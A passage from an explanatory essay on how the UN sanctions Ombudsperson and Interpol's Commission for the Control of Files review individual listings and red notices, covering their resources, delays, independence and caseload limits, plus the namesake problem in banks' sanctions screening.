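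The office also depends on the organisation whose decisions it examines. Malanjum reported that the UN Secretariat had let him manage his staff more independently, but that he did not have full autonomy. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson describes a case in which he could not interview a petitioner on time because there was no money for travel. The committee extended the deadline by two months. He considered these interviews critical for judging whether a petitioner was telling the truth, so cutting the travel budget could weaken the review even if the rules stayed the same.

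The office has no deputy either. When Malanjum announced in March 2025 that he would leave that October, he had recently accepted a petitioner's request and had to warn the petitioner that his departure would affect the case. The Security Council has renewed the office's mandate only until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

### Interpol's notices

Interpol passes information between the police forces of its member countries. Its best-known alert, the red notice, is a request to police around the world to find someone and provisionally arrest them so that the country seeking them can request extradition. It isn't an arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal force to give it. Interpol issues more than 10,000 red notices in a typical year. Its constitution forbids it from taking part in political matters, but a government that wants to pursue a critic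 abroad can accuse them of fraud.

Most red notices are visible only to police, so people often discover one when a border guard detains them. A successful challenge may not prevent another detention. In 2022, while in Croatia, Aysoltan Niyazova, a member of the Russian protest group Pussy Riot, successfully challenged a notice requested by Turkmenistan. She was later held at the border between Poland and Lithuania because Interpol had apparently never deleted the notice, according to *Reform on paper* by Red Notice Monitor, a blog critical of how governments use the system. Interpol invalidated the notice in February 2026, 24 years after issuing it. The blog criticizes Interpol for relying on the people affected to find such leftover entries.

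The Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files handles complaints. According to Interpol's *About the CCF*, one of its two chambers checks whether Interpol follows its rules when handling personal data, which is a form of patrol. The other chamber deals with requests from individuals, and so responds to alarms. People can ask whether Interpol holds data about them, ask for that data to be corrected or deleted, or ask the Commission to revise an earlier decision. The first kind of request has no real equivalent in the seasonal worker's case, because the worker received a letter. A person who suspects that a notice exists may need months to find out whether there is anything to complain about.

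The Commission considered five individual requests at its 1986 session. In 2024 it received 2,586 admissible requests, the most ever, according to *Lyon, France*, the law firm Estlund Law's summary of the Commission's annual report. If Interpol issued 10,000 red notices that year, there was about one request for every four notices. This ratio doesn't measure the share of wanted people who complain, because many requests come from people who only want to know whether they have a notice, and others concern notices from earlier years or different kinds of data. It would be fairer to compare requests for deletion with all notices still in force. If 1,000 people sought deletion and 60,000 notices were in force, the rate would be 1.7%.

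The Commission has four months to answer a request for access and nine months to decide a request for deletion. Bromund reports in *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL’s CCF* that it was still seriously late in deciding many of these requests in 2024. Bromund writes for a law firm that represents people under notices and has an interest in faster decisions, but the source for this claim is the Commission's own annual report. The delay matters more than in most disputes over money, because someone waiting for a decision may be detained or unable to cross a border.

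The Commission's independence is also open to question. Its chair, Teresa McHenry, told Interpol's General Assembly in November 2025 that the Commission was "an integral part of INTERPOL" (McHenry and Kamara, *Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*, 2025). She presumably meant to reassure the delegates, but a dissident might take the remark as a sign that the Commission is not independent. The European Criminal Bar Association's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) discusses the Commission's impartiality as a matter of public confidence.

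In one respect the Commission is stronger than the UN Ombudsperson, because Interpol has to carry out its decisions. But Interpol's member countries write the Commission's rules. At the same meeting in Marrakech, the General Assembly changed both the Commission's statute and the rules on handling data, according to *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute and Rules on the Processing of Data* (Bromund, Magri and Grossman, 2026). Governments that request notices can vote on such changes, unlike the people named in the notices. A domestic agency may also want to weaken the tribunal that hears complaints about it, but it usually needs the approval of a legislature that some of the complainants helped elect.

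### Reviewing grave decisions one by one

The best defence of both bodies is that their cases deserve individual attention. A listing or a red notice can deprive someone of their savings or liberty, so the affected person has a strong reason to challenge it, whereas most people don't contest automated penalties because they lose too little. The facts also differ from person to person. An Ombudsperson who travels to question a petitioner and compares the answers with intelligence from several governments may well reach a better decision than a tribunal that spends 20 minutes on a benefit appeal.

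This defence is fairly convincing for the sanctions list, which has only a few hundred names. The committee has decided about seven requests a year through the Ombudsperson. The same care would be impossible for a mass system. If a computer put 100,000 people on a list and 2% of them asked to be removed, an office working at that rate would need more than 280 years to answer them.

Interpol is already somewhere between these extremes. Its 2,586 requests amount to about ten every working day. According to Bromund, the Commission's delays have many causes, but the record number of requests probably added to them. More staff would help, but the Commission could also use what it learns from one case to find others. Suppose people challenge 50 notices from one government and the Commission deletes 30 of them, while another 1,000 from that government remain in force unchallenged. The 60% reversal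 rate wouldn't be the error rate for all the government's notices, but it would justify checking a random sample of 100 of the unchallenged ones. The chamber that carries out checks could do this without waiting for the people named in them to discover that they were wanted.

Outsiders can do much less. The Ombudsperson's reports are confidential, so a lawyer preparing a request can't read how the office reasoned in a similar one. Australians who received Robodebt notices likewise couldn't read the tribunal decisions against the scheme. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports when the committee removes someone, but he recognized that governments may share less intelligence if they expect the public to read about it.

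A short sanctions list can also lead to a large number of automated decisions at banks. Banks use software to compare customers' names with sanctions lists, and it can block people who merely share a name with somebody listed. If each of 300 listed people had 50 namesakes whose payments a bank stopped, 15,000 customers would be wronged. None of them would be on the list, so they could not ask the Ombudsperson to remove them, and most would have to start by complaining to the bank.
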